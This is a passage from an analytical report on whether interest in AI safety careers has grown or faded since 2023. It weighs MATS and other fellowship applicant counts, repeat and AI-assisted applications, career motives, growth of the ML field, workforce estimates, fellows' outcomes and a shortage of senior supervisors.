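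The survey doesn't show that ChatGPT had no effect. Many respondents had chosen their careers before it came out. Someone who joined a student group because of ChatGPT might still name the group, since that was where they met people and heard about jobs. The survey is better evidence of how people enter the field than of what first interested them in it.

Asya also describes how several people came to do work that Asya considers important. Most of them started before ChatGPT, through a book, friends or a student group. One of them, Adam, believed as a child that superintelligence would be dangerous but didn't expect anyone to build it in his lifetime. He joined a Harvard reading group, and as language models kept getting smarter, he became more convinced that the problem was urgent instead of getting used to the advances. But the new models strengthened a concern he already had, and one person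 chosen for his success is weak evidence about thousands of applicants.

Later entrants give some hints of newer interest. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to move into the field. Five of them saw public discussion of AI risk reaching professionals well outside the existing community, at a time when layoffs elsewhere were also freeing people to move. That suggests the audience was still growing after 2023. But most of the interviewees came forward after an earlier article on the same subject, so they aren't a representative sample.

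Their experience also shows why delays are common. Most had spent hundreds of hours on courses, applications, conferences and mentoring, often while working full-time. Someone who spends ten hours a week on this would need 30 weeks to reach 300 hours.

Fellows' ages are rougher evidence of whether their interest is new. Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that the median MATS fellow was 27, about 20% had no bachelor's degree yet and about 15% had a doctorate. A 27-year-old would have been about 24 when GPT-4 came out, old enough to apply right away. Most undergraduates not yet in their final year would still have been in high school. They couldn't realistically have applied in 2023, but they could have become worried about AI then.

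One fellow from the autumn 2026 round, who wrote *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), probably belongs to this younger group. The fellow had just graduated after three years at the University of Virginia, which suggests a start in autumn 2023. They had studied language models independently but knew very little about AI safety, and saw MATS as a faster way into the field than a master's degree. Knowing so little suggests that their interest was recent, but the account gives no date for when it began.

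If the same people from 2023 made up most of the later applicants, each round should have been older and better qualified than the last. The evidence is mixed. The share with doctorates rose from summer 2024 to winter 2026, as it would in an aging group. But MATS also says the share still enrolled in a degree has stayed fairly steady, which would require younger students to replace those who graduate. MATS had no enrollment data for summer 2024, so neither trend covers the whole period well. The median age of applicants in each round would be a better test, because in a fixed group it would rise by one year every year.

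### Data that would settle the matter

MATS has data that could answer part of this question, because it asked summer 2026 applicants how long they had been involved with AI safety. Many gave answers that were hard to convert into a number, and MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* uses only 1,235 of the 2,203 applications. The analysis tests whether longer involvement helped applicants get selected, and finds that it helped a little. If you picked at random one applicant whom a mentor had ranked and one whom no mentor had, the ranked applicant would have been involved for longer about 60% of the time.

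The distribution of those answers would be more informative. Anyone who reported less than two years of involvement in January 2026 had started after 2023. If most first-time applicants gave such answers, a delayed effect could explain only a minority of those applicants, unless people had become concerned long before they got involved. That is possible, because involvement means taking a course or joining a program, and someone might become concerned in 2023 and take a first course in 2025. Asking only successful fellows would also make interest look slightly older than it is among applicants, since selection favors people who have been involved for longer.

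A better dataset would record the year each applicant to every major program first seriously considered working on AI safety, and what prompted it. People misremember when their interests began, so it would also record when applicants took their first course, which could help catch the worst errors. MATS recommends tracking which earlier round returning applicants applied to and how they did. With an identifier shared between programs, researchers could also count each person once.

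Even then, a fair comparison would have to count only people who applied within a year of becoming interested, because by summer 2026 those who became interested in 2023 had had three years to apply and those who became interested in 2025 had had about one. If 200 people from 2023 and 400 from 2025 applied within a year, new interest had probably grown, although people might also have been acting faster. If only 50 from 2025 did, people whose interest was older would account for much more of the record round.

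## Other reasons why applicant counts could rise

Applicant counts can rise even if nobody has become more worried about AI, because rejected people try again or because a fellowship now leads to a well-paid job. MATS has the fullest records for testing such explanations, which would have to account for a 4.8-fold increase in its summer applicants between 2023 and 2026.

### Repeat applications

MATS rejects most applicants and encourages them to reapply. The pool of rejected applicants grows over time, so rounds can get larger even if the number of first-time applicants stays the same. Of the summer 2026 applicants, 567 had applied before and 1,633 had not.

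Counting only the first-timers in 2026 reduces the growth since summer 2023:

1,633 ÷ 461 ≈ 3.5

The average increase is then 52% a year instead of 69%. Repeat applications therefore account for at most a third of the 1,742 applicants MATS gained over the period.

The real share is probably smaller, because some of the 461 had also applied before. There can't have been many, since MATS had held only two open rounds by then, summer 2022, with about 94 applicants, and winter 2022–23. By contrast, the six rounds before summer 2026 drew 5,702 applications, and the 567 returning applicants equal about 10% of that total. If the same 10% held in 2023, and the winter 2022–23 round was as large as the one after it, about 55 of the 461 would have been returning applicants. The number of first-time applicants would then have grown fourfold, from about 406 to 1,633.

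Returning applicants also still wanted a place months or years after a rejection, which suggests that their interest had lasted. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers, so the returning group wasn't inflating the total with people who had no chance. They may have improved since their last attempt, or perhaps only the stronger candidates reapplied.

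Repeat applications may distort later counts more than this one. MATS now runs three rounds a year, which gives people more chances to reapply, and it made reapplying easier by letting people who had applied earlier in 2026 pre-fill their winter 2027 forms.

### Applications to several programs

People may also apply to more programs than before, which can inflate even a single program's count. For example, MATS gets more applicants if people who would once have applied only to ERA now apply to both.

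Applying to additional programs takes little extra time. One person who applied to seven programs in 2025 published a record of the hours spent. The initial forms for SPAR and MATS took eight and four hours, and those for the other five programs took nine hours in total. The applicant recommended putting effort into the MATS answers because most fellowships ask similar questions and the answers can be reused. Astra also accepted the coding score and references from the MATS application. Another applicant, who wrote *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, applied to Astra and OpenAI's safety fellowship before getting into MATS, so they probably appear in at least three programs' counts.

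This habit can't explain much of the rise at MATS, though. If the rise came only from the same people applying to more programs, at least 2,203 people must already have been applying to AI safety programs in summer 2023, and only about a fifth of them applied to MATS. ERA, the other fellowship with a known count for that summer, received 294 applications in AI. Unless other programs were turning away well over a thousand people, most of the 2026 applicants were not yet applying to any program in summer 2023.

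### Shorter forms and AI writing tools

The shorter form for summer 2026 may have attracted less interested people, especially since MATS advertised it in a reminder to an academic mailing list. An application counted in 2026 may therefore have taken much less work than one from 2023. The autumn 2026 fellow spent 35 to 40 hours on the whole process but only two on the first stage.

AI tools could have further reduced the effort of applying. MATS ran applicants' answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of the 2,104 applicants whose text it could check (37%). It flagged about half of the answers on technical governance and a third or more of those on experimental research, but only about a tenth of the writing samples.

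Even if none of those 772 people would have applied without AI, the summer 2026 round would have had 1,431 applicants, 3.1 times as many as in 2023. That assumption is extreme, because Pangram makes mistakes and may flag people who wrote their own answers and used ChatGPT or Grammarly to correct their English. Others would have written the answers themselves if they had needed to. ChatGPT was also available in 2023, so some of that year's 461 applicants may have used it.

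MATS still had roughly twice as many applicants as in 2023 after excluding everyone who reapplied or seems to have used AI. If all 772 applicants with flagged answers were first-time applicants, 861 first-time applicants without a flagged answer would remain, which is 1.9 times the whole 2023 pool. If flagged answers were equally common among new and returning applicants, about 1,030 would remain, or 2.2 times the 2023 pool.

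On the question that Pangram checked for the most people, mentors later ranked 5.1% of applicants whose answer was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer looked human. This would be consistent with AI tools bringing in weaker candidates, although weaker candidates might also rely on the tools more. But the first screen rejected only 212 people for clearly falling short. Many careless applications should have led to more rejections, unless the screen was too easy or AI made careless applications look competent.

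MATS recommends an explicit policy on AI for later application rounds, partly to deter its use. If applications fell sharply after such a policy and the form otherwise stayed the same, AI tools would seem a much bigger cause of the rise in applications than they do now.

### Advertising, pay and funding

Advertising brings in people who would have been just as interested a year earlier but had not heard of the program. MATS widened its outreach for summer 2023, mainly through social media, and also advertised to AI safety student groups, which had been growing. This happened before the first count in the series, so the 461 applicants already include anyone it brought in. Advertising could explain the later growth only if it increased beyond that level.

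MATS seems to have gone further in its recruiting by 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes the summer 2026 round as deliberately "over-recruited" at the first stage, with a scoring system to cut the pool down afterwards. MATS therefore partly chose the size of that pool. Nobody outside the program can tell how many applicants the extra recruiting brought in, but asking on the application form where people first heard of MATS would help show this.

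ARENA is a better comparison because its applications rose by more than half between January and May 2026 while it advertised mainly through the same channels.

Pay is easier to assess, because MATS cut it. The stipend fell from $40 an hour in summer 2023 to $30 that winter. Before the cut, MATS had asked former fellows the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average was $13.50 an hour, and more than a third would have taken part unpaid. The survey covered only people who had accepted the old stipend, so it could not include anyone put off by low pay, and MATS did hear of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. Still, applications fell only 7% that winter and doubled by the next winter.

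The stipend then took years to return to its 2023 rate of $40 an hour. For autumn 2026, MATS offered $5,000 a month, or about $31 an hour, again assuming 160 hours a month. It raised this to $6,400 for winter 2027, which only matches the 2023 rate without adjusting for inflation. The record summer round came before that increase, so better pay is a poor explanation for MATS's growth.

Anthropic's pay rose much more, by 83%, from $2,100 a week in a copy of its first fellowship advertisement to $3,850 for the May and July 2026 cohorts. The higher pay probably drew more applicants, but without Anthropic's applicant counts nobody can say how many. Some of them may also have applied to MATS or ARENA as a fallback, which would raise those programs' counts too. But applications to SPAR, which is unpaid, grew 2.5-fold in half a year.

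Funding explains the number of places better than the number of applicants. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of about $5 million over two years to BlueDot Impact for general support. Such a grant lets an organization hire staff and teach more people, even if interest hasn't grown. It can raise applications indirectly, by paying for advertisements or by making people think they have a good chance of getting in. But at MATS, the acceptance rate fell as the program grew, from 15% in winter 2023–24 to under 6% in summer 2026, which should have discouraged people who were only mildly interested.

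### Career motives

Career ambition is harder to rule out. A safety fellowship can now lead to a job at a leading AI company, so people might apply for the career benefit even if they care little about the risks of AI.

Anthropic's fellowship shows how applicant counts could rise for reasons other than interest in safety. Anthropic's first call for applications covered only safety research and welcomed newcomers who showed a genuine interest in developing safe AI. By June 2026 the program had five tracks, not all of them about safety. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026), an article for the technology careers site Built In, presented the program as "a Shot at an AI Career". Anthropic has hired more than 35% of its past fellows to work on AI safety, so the odds of a job are good. The company asks for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks, but applicants who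 mainly want a career in AI could say that they do.

A weak job market could push in the same direction. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used US payroll records to compare occupations by how much of their work AI can do. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while in the less exposed ones it grew about 10%. That leaves employment in the exposed group about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace:

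0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. A graduate who can't find a programming job has more time to apply for fellowships and more reason to take one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. But the cause hardly matters for applicant counts, because unemployed graduates need work either way.

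The timing fits only part of the growth. The gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, the period in which ARENA and SPAR set their records. But MATS grew fastest earlier, between 2023 and 2024. The median MATS fellow is also 27, slightly older than the affected group, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The autumn 2026 fellow had other options, with a software internship at a well-known company that summer, and gave up a place in a master's program at Carnegie Mellon University to join MATS.

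None of this sets an upper limit on the effect. Many more young people are looking for technical work than apply to AI safety programs, so a very small share of them could account for all 2,200 applicants in a round. To measure the effect, programs would need to ask applicants what else they had applied for. Someone who applied to five safety fellowships probably cares about safety or about research in that field, while someone who applied to MATS and 30 ordinary software jobs may just be looking for work.

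### Mentors' ratings of motivation

The best evidence on motives comes from fellows' mentors. In winter 2023–24, MATS asked mentors to rate each fellow's commitment to reducing AI risk from 1 to 10. A 5 meant that the fellow was partly motivated by reducing AI risk but might switch to something else if it became too inconvenient. The median rating was 8, and 85% of fellows got at least a 6.

MATS gave these figures in an argument about where its fellows wanted to work. Before a career fair that winter, 23 fellows named the organizations they most wanted to meet, and the top three were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. One critic thought that government institutes, independent evaluators and new organizations would often be more useful places to work, and wondered what the ranking showed about the program's culture. The ranking doesn't necessarily show careerism, because 44% of fellows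 that round worked on interpretability, and some of the strongest teams in that subject are at AI companies.

Another critic objected to using mentors as judges. Many worked at the same companies or closely with them, so they had made the very choice in question and might not see it as a sign of weak commitment. MATS replied with a comparison:

| | Mentors at leading AI companies | Other mentors |
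|---|---|---|
| Average rating of their fellows | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Fellows rated 6 or higher | 78% | 90% |

Mentors at the companies therefore rated fellows less generously, which weakens the charge that they overlooked careerism. MATS thought these mentors judged more strictly or had less committed fellows, and probably both. The critic thought it much more likely that the fellows were less committed. If that's right, the companies attract people who care less about risk, as the career explanation predicts, though the difference is small. MATS also found that 63% of the fellows rated 5 or lower had a mentor at one of these companies, but only about nine people, 15% of the cohort of 63, were rated that low.

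A more basic problem with using the ratings to explain the growth in applications is that they cover only people who had passed a demanding selection, in a round with 429 applicants. The 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026 could have had quite different motives.

Someone who wanted only a career in AI could use a fellowship to get a job making models more capable. Of the 72 former fellows who answered a 2024 MATS survey, one was doing such work. But more than half of those invited did not reply, and people who had left safety may have been less willing to answer. Safety jobs at AI companies can also be prestigious and well paid, so someone could take one out of ambition.

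Applicants are often both worried about AI and looking for an interesting, secure job, and better job prospects may let them act on the worry. Applications would then rise without any increase in concern, although the new applicants' concern would be real.

### The AI boom

AI safety might also have grown simply because AI did. If a fixed share of people in machine learning apply to safety programs, the number of applicants will triple when the field triples in size.

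Records from two of the main research conferences, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), give a rough idea of the field's growth. The attendance figures and the 2026 paper count come from ICML (2026). The earlier ICML counts come from a forum discussion, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?*, and the ICLR counts come from a post by the forum user root in *Record-Breaking Submissions*.

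| Measure | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 | Growth factor, 2023–2025 | Growth factor, 2025–2026 | Growth factor, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS summer applicants | 461 | 1,454 | 2,210 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Papers submitted to ICML | 6,538 | 12,107 | 24,661 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Papers submitted to ICLR | 4,955 | 11,672 | 19,797 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| ICML attendance | 7,921 | over 8,000 | 22,789 | about 1.0 | about 2.8 | 2.9 |

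The growth in MATS applicants was close to normal for the field. Over the three years, applicant numbers outgrew paper counts at both conferences by only 20% to 27%. The number of first-time applicants in 2026 was 3.5 times the total number of applicants in 2023, which is slightly less growth than at either conference.

MATS's lead also came entirely from the first two years. From 2025 to 2026, its applicants grew by at most half, while ICML submissions doubled. Applications per submitted paper fell by 10% to 25% that year. This is what habituation would look like in a growing field, with applicants rising every year but making up a shrinking share of the people who could apply. Applications to ARENA and SPAR grew faster. ARENA's doubled between September 2025 and May 2026, and SPAR's grew 3.5-fold in a year, according to the rough estimate for fall 2025.

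But one researcher can submit several papers, so submissions can grow faster than the number of researchers. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complained about authors who submit many small variations on the same theme, and thought that generative AI made this worse. The doubling in ICML's count could also be partly an artifact, because the 2025 count leaves out papers rejected without review and the 2026 count may include them. Attendance avoids these problems, but it depends on the location and the venue's capacity, and ICML sold out in 2026 for the first time. MATS's growth since 2023 was 66% faster than the field's, as measured by attendance.

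Not all applicants come from machine learning. Of the 2,203 people who applied for summer 2026, 1,683 chose the experimental track and 445 chose policy and strategy, with some choosing both. Growth in machine learning is a reasonable comparison for applications to the experimental track but a poor one for policy and strategy.

Most of these reasons are compatible with lasting interest. If the field and safety applications both quadrupled, the average person in AI was as likely to apply in 2026 as in 2023. Habituation to three years of frequent model releases should have made them less likely to apply.

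That reply works only if the people in the field stayed the same, and in a field growing this fast most of them are new. Newcomers may apply in their first year or two, before the topic becomes familiar, while those who arrived in 2023 lose interest. The application rate could stay constant for as long as the field kept growing, even if each person eventually lost interest. Testing this would require tracking the application rates of people who entered machine learning in the same year, which can't be worked out from conference totals.

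### How much each cause could explain

The table ranks the causes by the largest share of MATS's growth from summer 2023 to summer 2026 that each could plausibly explain. The order is a judgment, especially for career motives and advertising, which nobody has measured. The shares can't be added together because several causes can apply to the same person, such as a newcomer to AI who wants a job, applies to six programs and uses ChatGPT to fill in the forms.

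| Cause | Most it could explain | Main reason to expect less |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI as a whole | A 2.9- to 4-fold rise, out of 4.8-fold | MATS grew much faster than the field until 2025 |
| Career motives | Unknown, possibly most of the recent growth | MATS grew fastest before the job market for young workers was at its worst |
| AI writing tools | 44% of the added applicants | Many of these people would have applied anyway |
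| Repeat applications | A third of the added applicants | Some of the 2023 applicants had applied before too |
| More advertising | Unknown, probably a modest part | MATS had already widened its outreach by 2023, and ARENA grew through the same channels |
| Applications to several programs | A small part at MATS, more in totals across programs | Too few people seem to have been applying elsewhere in 2023 |
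| Pay and funding | Very little | MATS cut its stipend, and its acceptance rate fell |

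## From training to jobs

Applying to a fellowship takes hours and finishing one takes months, but taking a job in AI safety can mean giving up another career. If the additional applicants had cared only mildly about AI risk, few of them would probably have taken such jobs. The field has grown, and most fellows whose careers have been traced still work in it. But employers reject many more people than they hire, so the number of new workers is a better measure of how many people the field can employ than of how many want to join.

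### The size of the field

In September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit in which two half-time workers count as one. About 600 of them did technical work and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. McAleese's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical. These totals imply average growth of 40% a year:

(1,100 ÷ 400)^(1/3) ≈ 1.40

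McAleese also fitted a curve to the technical numbers since 2010, which gave growth of only 21% a year. The curve leaves out non-technical work, which grew faster, and it includes the years before 2020, when the field grew slowly.

A bigger problem is that the totals for 2022 and 2025 come from different lists. McAleese searched for AI safety organizations and recorded when each one started and roughly how many people it employed. The 2025 lists are longer, and many of the added organizations already existed in 2022. Adding up the staff of all the organizations on the 2025 lists that were already operating in 2022 gives about 400 technical and 290 non-technical FTEs, or roughly 700 in total, instead of the original 2022 total of 400.

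| Basis | 2022 | 2025 | Average yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published totals, non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Published totals, all work | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |
| Published totals, technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Curve fitted to technical FTEs since 2010 | – | – | 21% |
| 2025 lists used for both years, all work | about 700 | about 1,100 | 16% |

The 16% rate is too low because the new model treats every organization as if it had been as large in 2022 as in 2025, which McAleese confirmed to readers. Anthropic, for example, is listed with 40 technical FTEs in every year from 2021. The real rate was probably between 16% and 40%. Even 40% is slower than the growth in applications to MATS, which averaged 45% to 69% a year after 2023.

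The model also cannot show a group shrinking, because groups in it can only appear, stay the same size and close. It lists OpenAI with 15 technical FTEs in every year from 2016, so the curve reflects neither the growth nor the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. That team had about 20 members in 2023, and OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024.

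Readers found other errors. The technical list included Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs, which McAleese agreed was a mistake. A member of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18, not the listed 10, and said many academics and Chinese groups were missing. The non-technical list probably overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, where an employee thought perhaps a quarter of the work concerned the risks of very advanced AI.

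One reader thought growth was leveling off in 2025, and McAleese replied that the year wasn't over. The technical list has 14 organizations that started in 2022, 10 in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 5 in the first nine months of 2025. At that pace, seven or so would start in 2025, about half as many as in 2024, so the missing months explain only part of the drop. But new organizations are the hardest to find, and the model can't show whether existing ones were hiring. The apparent leveling-off is therefore weak evidence of fading interest.

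Nobody seems to have published a newer headcount, but research papers offer an independent check. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by subject. It classified 160 papers from 2023 as AI safety, 580 from 2024 and 1,282 from 2025. Safety's share of all the papers rose from 1.5% to 6.4% from 2023 to 2025, so growth in AI research overall can't explain the whole increase. Silva criticizes the field for ignoring harm to Black people and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its growth.

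More papers don't necessarily mean more people who are worried about AI, though. A company may want a model to follow instructions only because customers will pay for it. The number of people also depends heavily on who counts as working on AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) covers 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics, by 20,690 authors. Even if only half of those authors wrote about safety, they would outnumber McAleese's 1,100 FTEs about nine to one. Most had probably written one or two relevant papers while working mainly on something else.

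### What became of fellows

MATS (2024) surveyed fellows from its first four rounds, who had been out of the program for roughly a year or more. Of the 72 respondents, 49% had a job or internship in alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend) or the related field of control. Another 29% did alignment research independently. Independent research shows commitment but isn't a job, and one former fellow found living on short-term grants too stressful to try again.

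Only 46% of an estimated 157 former fellows replied to the survey, and about 56 respondents were still doing alignment work. The share of all former fellows doing so could have been anywhere from 36%, if no non-respondents were, to 90%, if all of them were. The share with a job or internship could have been as low as 22%.

Later figures from MATS are higher. In late 2025, Kidd reported that 80% of those who took part before 2025 worked on AI safety and that 10% had founded an organization or team in the field. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 round, it gave the same 80% for all its alumni. Including recent alumni matters because they are often on a funded extension and haven't yet had to find a job. MATS didn't explain how it calculated the 80% or what counts as working on AI safety.

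MATS also surveyed former fellows in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, but the results are inconclusive. MATS (2026) warns that respondents tended to be successful and engaged, so the results are best read as an upper bound. The published table is also hard to believe, because it lists 94% of the latest group's 18 respondents as working at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company. Either the categories overlap or someone coded the answers wrongly.

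The broadest evidence comes from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and GovAI. Clay found that about 80% were still in AI safety, which agrees with the figure from MATS. The estimate is rough because Clay relied on AI tools and personal judgment and had no formal definition of AI safety work. The sample is also limited to people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field have less reason to do, and it includes current fellows, who are in the field by definition.

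Being "in AI safety" doesn't always mean having a job. Clay found that 11% of the group did another fellowship afterwards, as did 20% of those from ERA. About 30 people, or 4.5%, were at leading AI companies but not on their safety teams.

Anthropic's figures are easier to interpret because they concern a single employer. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic AI Fellows Program* (2025) reports Anthropic's announcement that it had hired 40% of its first cohort full-time. If the cohort had the planned 10 to 15 fellows, that would be four to six people. If Anthropic's later figure of over 35% held for all 200 or so fellows, it would mean about 70 hires, but the actual number is probably lower because the 200 may include fellows who hadn't finished.

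### Selection and the missing comparison group

None of these figures shows how many fellows would have entered the field anyway. MATS picks people who are already good at research and eager to do it, and many of them might have found a safety job without the program. If 80% of a program's graduates get safety jobs but 60% would have done so anyway, the program has raised their chances by 20 percentage points.

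BlueDot made a rare attempt to estimate how many people its early 2022 alignment course led into AI safety work. It found that 105 of the 342 people it accepted began working on AI safety afterwards, but that only about 20 did so because of the course. The other 85 or so had already been interested in such careers, and BlueDot thought the course had helped them start sooner.

For summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 63 applicants who didn't get an offer. At least one mentor wanted each of them, so MATS could show much more clearly what its program adds by comparing their careers with those of the fellows.

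A fellow who would have found a safety job without MATS is just as committed as one who wouldn't have, so who deserves the credit matters less for judging whether interest lasted. The more serious problem is that these outcomes cover so few applicants. MATS turns most of them away, and nobody has followed those it rejected. Some will have found other ways into the field and others will have given up, but their numbers are unknown.

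### Too few supervisors

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about whom they needed. Technical organizations had plenty of promising beginners to choose from but too few senior researchers to supervise them. One senior person can guide only a few juniors well, so even a well-funded organization can't hire many at once. Internal limits on staff numbers also kept some large employers from growing when they had room to.

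Employers therefore looked for people who could work almost unsupervised from the start. They trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose standards they knew, more than degrees, interviews or publications. This makes a fellowship valuable as a kind of long job interview. Some managers thought three months was still too short to tell who could work independently. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

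MATS describes the interviews as impressions rather than measurements, and few of them concerned policy. MATS also has an interest in showing that employers value fellowships. But it mostly trains junior researchers, so it gains little by reporting that the field can't absorb them, which makes that finding more credible.

Job advertisements also suggest that there are few openings for beginners. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) lists 69 open positions at eight safety organizations on June 17, 2026. About four of these (6%) were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count covers one day and only a few employers, and many jobs are never advertised. Still, SPAR alone received 6,000 applications for its fall 2026 round.

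Experienced people struggle to get in as well. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organization received 670 applications for a single position, yet jobs in the field stay open for months. Some employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) wondered how a field could be short of people when each opening seems to attract hundreds of applicants with excellent credentials.

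Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gives two explanations. Applicants with strong credentials often lack the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires. Also, a problem can need more people while the organizations working on it have too few managers to take them on. 80,000 Hours also runs a headhunting service with a database of more than 16,000 candidates. De Santis writes in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles* that the service ran 187 searches for 79 organizations in one quarter but has helped place only a little over 40 people since 2025.

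### Hires as a measure of capacity

Hires, like fellowship places and course enrollment, can rise while interest falls, because the number of jobs limits how many people enter the field. In this invented example, employers fill every opening and have 25% more openings each year:

| Year | Qualified people who want a job | Openings | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 800 | 125 | 125 |
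| 3 | 400 | 156 | 156 |

Interest halves in the third year, but hires still rise by a quarter. The drop in interest would show up in hiring figures only if fewer than 156 qualified people still wanted a job. Similarly, if openings had stayed at 100, hires would have been flat in the second year even though interest rose a lot.

The growth of the AI safety workforce since 2022 shows that at least several hundred more people were willing to do this work for a living, but it can't show whether the number who wanted to was rising or falling.

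Senior openings are different, because employers say they can't fill them. More experienced people entering the field would be better evidence of interest, and a few are making sacrifices to get in. At least three of the 18 career changers interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. But several organizations said they had trouble judging experience from outside the field, so even senior hiring depends partly on whether employers recognize the value of a candidate's experience.

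The gap between training and jobs seems to be widening. In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, Clay argued in 2025 that fellowships together received more applications each year than there were people working in the field. An April 2026 estimate was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year. If 80% of them went on to work in AI safety, that would be 1,600 to 2,000 people, more than McAleese's estimate for the entire field.

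Part of the explanation may be that the field is larger than McAleese's lists suggest. The 80,000 Hours job board carried 3,654 postings in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026, or about 1,200 a year. That is far more than the 100 to 250 FTEs the field seems to have added each year. However, some of the postings were to replace people who left, and many were for information security jobs at AI companies.

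Many of the 2026 fellows were probably in part-time programs such as SPAR and would return to a degree or an existing job. Even so, the 80% figure comes mostly from people who finished earlier, when fewer fellows were competing for work, so it may be a poor guide to outcomes for the 2026 group.

Some newcomers have stopped applying. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* is by someone who began a full-time move into AI safety in March 2025 and spent about seven months mainly applying. The writer concluded that beginners could rarely get "entry-level" jobs and advised readers with enough savings to start working on the problem without one. People who follow this advice are highly committed, but they appear in neither the application counts nor the hiring figures.

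Former fellows who found organizations create jobs for others. Two organizations that came out of MATS, Apollo Research and Timaeus, account for 27 technical FTEs on McAleese's list. If more fellows founded organizations, hires could rise quickly without any new interest among applicants, because many qualified people are already waiting for jobs.

### Departures and closed groups

McAleese's technical list includes three groups that had closed, all in 2024: Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, an alignment group at New York University, and the research side of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organizations in the field. Together they had 25 FTEs, about 4% of the list's total. The true losses were probably larger, since someone searching in 2025 would easily miss a small group that had closed years before.

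A closure doesn't necessarily mean that anyone lost interest. MIRI is also on the non-technical list, as an organization that began advocacy work in 2024. OpenAI's Superalignment team broke up after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, but Leike joined Anthropic within weeks to continue the same kind of research. A count of departures from company safety teams would include Leike as a loss, even though he stayed in the field.

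Other people leave the field. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was a postdoc in another subject and thought about alignment only in their spare time. Another said MATS had made them feel out of place in the AI safety community and had weakened their interest. A correction to the survey report names two former fellows who had joined Anthropic's pretraining team, one of whom was also working on alignment. Pretraining is the main stage of building a language model, so this work mostly makes models more capable.

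People may leave more often because they are discouraged than because they have grown used to new models and stopped worrying. One former fellow had spent years applying for every safety job that suited their circumstances and had begun to doubt that they would be of much use in one. Headcounts can't distinguish between these reasons. Asking people why they left would, but nobody seems to have done this on a large scale. Without a record of departures, it is also impossible to say how many people join each year, since a field that grows by 200 workers might have hired 200, or hired 400 and lost half of them.

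### AI and junior research jobs

Advances in AI could reduce hiring even if interest stays high. Most of the technical organizations that MATS interviewed wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, which is the usual job of a junior researcher. But they expected to need fewer of them within two to five years, as AI took over more of the work.

Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had changed completely in three years and that they were starting to let AI agents build entire features. Senior engineers got more out of these tools because they could see when the code was badly designed. Junior engineers often accepted what the AI wrote, and someone then had to rewrite it. The managers therefore expected to value judgment more, such as the ability to choose a promising research question. Many also expected a growing need for people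 who can start new lines of research, manage projects or explain technical findings to governments.

These were predictions, and MATS hadn't formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up. The author's impression was that the general direction had been right but the emphasis was shifting. If the managers are right again, junior hiring will fall for reasons unrelated to how worried people are about AI. Beginners would also lose jobs where they might have learned to supervise others, which could worsen the shortage of senior researchers.
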